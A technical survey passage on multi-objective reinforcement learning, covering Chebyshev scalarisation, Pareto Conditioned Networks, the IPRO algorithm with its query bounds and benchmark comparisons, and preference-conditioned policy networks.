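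Every Pareto-optimal policy gets the lowest score under some choice of weights. One such choice makes each weight inversely proportional to the policy's shortfall in that objective, so that all its weighted shortfalls are equal. Another policy could then get a lower score only by having a smaller shortfall in every objective, which is impossible because the first policy is Pareto-optimal. (If the policy reaches the ideal in some objective, the ideal point is first raised slightly to avoid dividing by zero.) *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this result for both stochastic and deterministic policies.

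In the other direction, they prove only that every winner under positive weights is weakly Pareto optimal, because policies can tie. For example, an action worth (12, 10) would dominate a₃ but tie with it at equal weights, since both fall 20 short on the second objective. Adding a small multiple of the sum of all shortfalls to the score breaks the tie in favour of the better policy.

Chebyshev scalarisation is useful for stochastic policies too, because its weights give more control over the trade-off than those of a weighted sum. With weights w and 1 − w, the best stochastic policy in the running example has value (30w, 30(1 − w)), so w = 0.6 gives exactly (18, 12). As we saw earlier, a weighted sum can't single out this point.

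The drawback is that the score of a run is not the sum of the scores of its steps. Suppose the ideal point is (3, 3), both weights are ½, and two steps earn (0, 3) and (3, 0). Together the steps reach the ideal point, so the run's weighted shortfall is 0, but each step scored separately has a weighted shortfall of 1.5. An agent therefore can't maximise a step-by-step reward in the usual way.

Qiu and colleagues avoid this by adding a second set of weights, which shifts towards whichever objective has the largest weighted shortfall. For stochastic policies, their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² runs to get within ε of the best score. In another version, the agent explores once and can then compute a policy for any number of user preferences.

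These algorithms rely on mixture policies, and Qiu and colleagues leave the deterministic case open. In the running example, a method that maximises a weighted sum in each round and adjusts the weights between rounds would switch between a₁ and a₂. The mixture would approach (15, 15), but the method would never select a₃, the policy that a deterministic agent needs.

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar divide for agents that learn from a teacher's comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Comparisons made under all weights recover a convex front, but a non-convex front requires specially designed weights.

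A simpler remedy is to keep training with weights but stop using them to decide which policies to discard. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) stores every policy it finds that no other stored policy dominates. It would keep a₃ if training produced it, but training is not guaranteed to do so. The method achieved the highest hypervolume in every test environment.

### Training a network to reach a chosen return

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) avoids scalarisation. Its network, PCN, takes the current state, the return the user wants from that state on, and the number of steps in which to collect it, and outputs an action.

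PCN learns from the agent's own past runs. Whatever return the agent collected, its actions show one way of collecting it. Suppose a three-step run in the running example takes a₁, a₂ and a₃, and there is no discounting. This gives three training examples:

| Steps left | Return wanted | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (4, 4) | a₁ |
| 2 | (1, 4) | a₂ |
| 1 | (1, 1) | a₃ |

The network learns to predict the action from the other two columns and the state, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label. After each action, the agent subtracts the reward it receives from its remaining target return. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) applies the same procedure to public health measures.

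To find better policies, PCN takes an undominated return from its stored runs, raises the target for one objective by a random amount, and tries to reach the new target. The increase is at most one standard deviation of the undominated returns in that objective, which keeps the target close to returns already in the stored runs. PCN also favours stored runs whose returns are spread out, since otherwise it might keep repeating a few similar policies. It samples actions at random during training, and after training it always takes the action with the highest confidence.

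Reymond and colleagues tested PCN on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine problem described earlier, whose concave front has ten points. PCN recovered all ten. A competing method, which trains separate policies with different weights on the objectives, found only the two extremes. But it achieved 98% of PCN's average hypervolume, so that measure barely reflected the eight missing policies. The largest gap between the true front and the policies found showed the difference much more clearly, averaging 0.04 for PCN and 0.67 for the other method.

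PCN works best when the environment is deterministic. Suppose an action earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. From the runs that earned 10, the network learns to choose that action when the user wants a return of 10, even though its expected return is only 5. PCN is also not guaranteed to find the whole front.

### Closing off the space of possible returns

*Divide and Conquer* provides such a guarantee, at least in theory, for environments with random transitions and for any class of policies. Its method, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), repeatedly looks for a policy in a region that might still contain one, and then rules out part of that region:

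1. Maximise each objective separately to find the ideal point, and minimise each separately to find a lower corner. All Pareto-optimal value vectors lie in the box between these two points.
2. Choose a point at a lower corner of the unexplored region, called the referent. Use a subroutine, called a Pareto oracle, to look for a Pareto-optimal policy that is strictly better than the referent in every objective.
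3. If the oracle finds one, add it to the front. Rule out everything it dominates, and everything strictly better than it in all objectives.
4. If the oracle finds none, rule out everything strictly better than the referent.
5. Stop when the unexplored region is small enough.

After the oracle finds a policy, the search can rule out both the points that policy dominates and any points strictly better in every objective. The user doesn't need dominated policies, and if a policy strictly better in every objective existed, the oracle would not have returned this one.

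For stationary deterministic policies in the running example, the box runs from (0, 0) to (30, 30). IPRO already knows a₁ and a₂ from the first step, and then needs three queries:

| Referent | Oracle's result | What remains unexplored | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | The whole box | 30 |
| (0, 0) | a₃, worth (10, 10) | Two rectangles, above and to the right of a₃'s lower-left quarter | 10 |
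| (10, 0) | No policy | First return from 0 to 10, second from 10 to 30 | 10 |
| (0, 10) | No policy | Nothing | 0 |

The error bound limits how much better an undiscovered policy could be than those already found. After IPRO has found a₃, any undiscovered policy with a first return above 10 must have a second return of at most 10. The upper corner of the rectangle containing such policies is therefore (30, 10), which is no better than a₁ on the first objective and 10 better on the second. The other rectangle gives the same bound with the objectives swapped. So for every policy that IPRO might have missed, the user already has one that is at most 10 worse in any objective.

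To calculate the bound in general, IPRO measures the distance from each upper corner of the unexplored region to the closest known policy and reports the largest. Distance here means the largest difference in any objective. The bound never rises, so a user can stop early and still know how good the list is. With three or more objectives, a new policy can affect several corners at once, which complicates the updates.

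### How many queries are enough?

If the user accepts an error of τ, IPRO needs only a limited number of queries. Let kᵢ be the number of steps of size τ needed to cross the box in objective i, rounded up. The limit is

k₁ × k₂ × … × k_d − (k₁ − 1) × (k₂ − 1) × … × (k_d − 1)

where d is the number of objectives. With two objectives and ten steps in each, this is 100 − 81 = 19. With three objectives it is 1,000 − 729 = 271, and with four it is 3,439.

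The formula comes from dividing the box into cells with sides of length τ. Two cells can't both contain points of the front if one is strictly higher in every objective, because its points would dominate those in the other. The proof shows that the largest set of cells without such a pair has as many cells as there are along the box's upper faces. With two objectives and 10 cells per side, these faces are the top row and the right-hand column, which share one cell and so contain 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 cells.

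The limit on the number of queries is polynomial in 1/τ for a fixed number of objectives, but it grows exponentially with the number of objectives. It also does not account for how long each query takes.

With τ = 0, IPRO needs two further assumptions to approach the exact front in the limit. The front must consist of finitely many continuous pieces, each of which may be a single point, and the oracle must be able to return every point on it. Stochastic policies in a finite MDP satisfy the first assumption, but deterministic policies with memory may not. For example, if an agent can choose only between a₁ and a₂ and γ = ⅓, its possible returns form the Cantor set described earlier, which has infinitely many separate pieces. The guarantee for positive τ doesn't depend on the first assumption.

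### Each query is a constrained problem

Given a referent r and a tolerance τ, the oracle can solve the constrained MDP

maximise V₁ + … + V_d subject to Vᵢ ≥ rᵢ + τ for every objective i

Any solution is Pareto optimal. If another policy dominated it, that policy would also satisfy the constraints and have a higher sum, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to stochastic and deterministic policies. If no policy satisfies the constraints, the query fails.

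In the running example, take r = (0, 0) and τ = 1. a₁ and a₂ each have a sum of 30, so without the constraints they beat a₃, which has 20. The constraints exclude a₁ and a₂ because each earns nothing on one objective, so a₃ is the best remaining stationary deterministic policy. Maximizing an equal-weight sum can therefore find a policy in a dip once constraints remove the policies on either side.

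For stochastic policies with a known model, linear programming solves each query in polynomial time. The number of queries is also polynomial when the number of objectives is fixed, so the whole computation takes polynomial time. For deterministic policies, IPRO reduces the search for a front to a manageable number of queries, but each query can be NP-hard, as in the constrained problems discussed earlier.

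For stationary deterministic policies, a mixed-integer program can often solve a query in practice. The experiments in *Divide and Conquer* instead use reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a model but may fail to find the best policy.

### Replacing the oracle with a learning algorithm

The learned oracles maximise an achievement scalarising function, which measures how far a policy exceeds the referent instead of how far it falls short of the ideal. With zᵢ and nᵢ as the highest and lowest values of objective i in the box, let

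gᵢ = (Vᵢ − rᵢ)/(zᵢ − nᵢ)

The score is then the smallest gᵢ plus a small number ρ times the sum of all the gᵢ. Dividing by the width of the box prevents an objective with large values from dominating the others.

At the referent (0, 0) in the running example, repeating a₁ gives gains of 1 and 0, and repeating a₃ gives ⅓ and ⅓. With ρ = 0.01, a₁ scores 0.01 and a₃ scores 0.34. If ρ were 0, only policies above the referent could have a positive score, but a dominated policy might tie for the best score. A positive ρ prevents such ties, but the best-scoring policy may then lie outside the region the oracle was supposed to search.

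*Divide and Conquer* adapts three standard algorithms to maximise this score: DQN, which learns the values of actions, and A2C and PPO, which adjust a policy directly. All three receive the rewards collected so far as part of the state, which gives the deterministic policy a memory. The networks also take the referent as an input, so they can reuse what they learned from earlier queries. A2C and PPO train stochastic policies and then take the most likely action. The experiments suggest that these policies usually become almost deterministic during training, but if a policy remains stochastic, always taking its most likely action could change its returns.

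The DQN version also scores actions incorrectly, because it adds the expected future return to the rewards collected in the current run, when the score should depend on expected returns over all runs. Suppose the agent has collected either (10, 0) or (0, 10), with equal probability, and the goal is to maximise the smaller of the two expected returns. The agent can now earn (3, 3), (4, 0) or (0, 4). Always taking (3, 3) gives expected returns of (8, 8). But after (10, 0), taking (0, 4) would raise the smaller total to 4, while (3, 3) would raise it only to 3. The agent therefore takes (0, 4), and for the same reason it takes (4, 0) after (0, 10), so its expected returns are only (7, 7).

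The agent's choice would be right for a user who cares about individual runs, because the smaller of the two returns in each run is 4 instead of 3. The rule therefore optimizes a different objective from the one IPRO's guarantee covers. The two objectives are the same if every run of a policy collects the same rewards.

Since a learned oracle can be wrong, IPRO checks its results for contradictions. If a new policy is strictly better than one it had accepted as Pareto optimal, or lies in a region it had ruled out, an earlier query must have returned a wrong result. IPRO then corrects that query and replays the later ones, reusing their results where it can. This works only if a later query exposes the mistake. In the running example, if the oracle missed a₃ at the first referent, (0, 0), IPRO would rule out the rest of the box and stop, reporting an error bound of 0 when the true error was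 10.

### IPRO against methods that use weights

*Divide and Conquer* compares the three versions of IPRO with PCN and with two methods based on weighted sums, GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning. The tests were Deep Sea Treasure, with two objectives; Minecart, where a cart collects two kinds of ore while trying to save fuel; and MO-Reacher, where the agent tries to stay close to four balls. The table gives the average error over five runs, meaning how much one would have to improve the policies found to match every point on the front:

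| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The errors are relative to the best policies found across all the methods, since the true front is not always known. They aren't comparable across columns because the objectives have different scales.

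On Deep Sea Treasure, methods that use weighted sums missed policies in the concave regions, as theory predicts. Envelope Q-learning's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47. IPRO and PCN recovered the complete front in most runs. IPRO tended to need more experience than PCN because it learns one policy per query, while PCN learns many at once.

On Minecart, both weighted-sum methods had smaller errors than any version of IPRO, as expected, since Minecart has a convex front by design. On another measure, though, IPRO did best when it used PPO or A2C. That measure is the largest loss, across many simulated users with different increasing utility functions, from having to choose among the policies found.

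On MO-Reacher, whose front is mostly convex, IPRO with A2C had the smallest error, but IPRO with DQN did worse than GPI-LS. The DQN version also did badly on Minecart. Its use of collected rewards instead of expected ones is probably not the only cause of its poor results, because MO-Reacher's transitions are deterministic.

None of the three tests combines a concave front with random transitions, the case where IPRO's generality matters most. Deep Sea Treasure has a concave front but is deterministic, and Minecart is random but has a convex front. The experiments also provide little evidence about the limit on queries, because τ was 0 for Deep Sea Treasure and 10⁻¹⁵ for the other two. With MO-Reacher's four objectives, such a small τ gives a limit far larger than the number of queries a run could make in the three days allowed on a single processor core.

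### One network for every set of weights

Recent methods often train a single network that takes the user's weights as an input, so the user can change the weights without retraining. Many of these methods use a smooth version of Chebyshev scalarisation, which replaces the maximum with a function that is easier to optimise. In this function, the largest weighted shortfall counts most, but the others also count a little.

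*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves that, for stochastic policies, each set of positive weights selects exactly one Pareto-optimal value vector, and that small changes in the weights move that vector only slightly. In theory, trying closely spaced weights therefore gives closely spaced points along the Pareto front.

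The algorithm turns each round into an ordinary MDP. It gives more weight to objectives with large shortfalls and penalizes moving too far from the previous policy. The gap to the best score shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of rounds. In a test with four states, two actions and 100 sets of weights, weighted sums returned only the corners of the Pareto front, while the algorithm also found many points between them.

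Kubo and colleagues then tested a neural network version on eight standard tasks with discrete actions. Among six methods, it ranked 1.75 on average for hypervolume, compared with 4.25 for weighted sums. These results don't show that it can find deterministic policies in dips, because the theory relies on the convex set that stochastic policies achieve.

With deterministic policies, a small change in the weights can greatly change the best policy. In the running example, the best stationary deterministic policy under Chebyshev scalarisation switches from (10, 10) to (30, 0) as w passes 0.6. A network that responds smoothly to its inputs may have trouble learning such a switch.

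*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of network on resource allocation in a simulated city. Its 19 problems include fronts with dips and separate segments, and the trained agents act deterministically during evaluation. An agent trained with smooth Chebyshev scalarisation did better on the hardest non-convex problems than three competing methods, but still struggled when the front was both non-convex and broken into pieces.

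Sharp thresholds in the rewards caused some of the trouble. For example, an objective might give no reward until the city produces more than five units. A sensible policy either produces more than five or uses the resources elsewhere. On one problem with such rewards, the agent often compromised by producing too little to earn any reward, which wasted resources that could have served the other objective.

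Some of the failures again did not show up in hypervolume. Pareto Set Learning had the highest hypervolume on most problems, but on three problems with five objectives, only 16%, 9% and 22% of the solutions it produced for different weights were undominated by its other solutions. If a user entered a set of weights, the same network could therefore usually have produced a policy from different weights that was better on at least one objective and no worse on the others.
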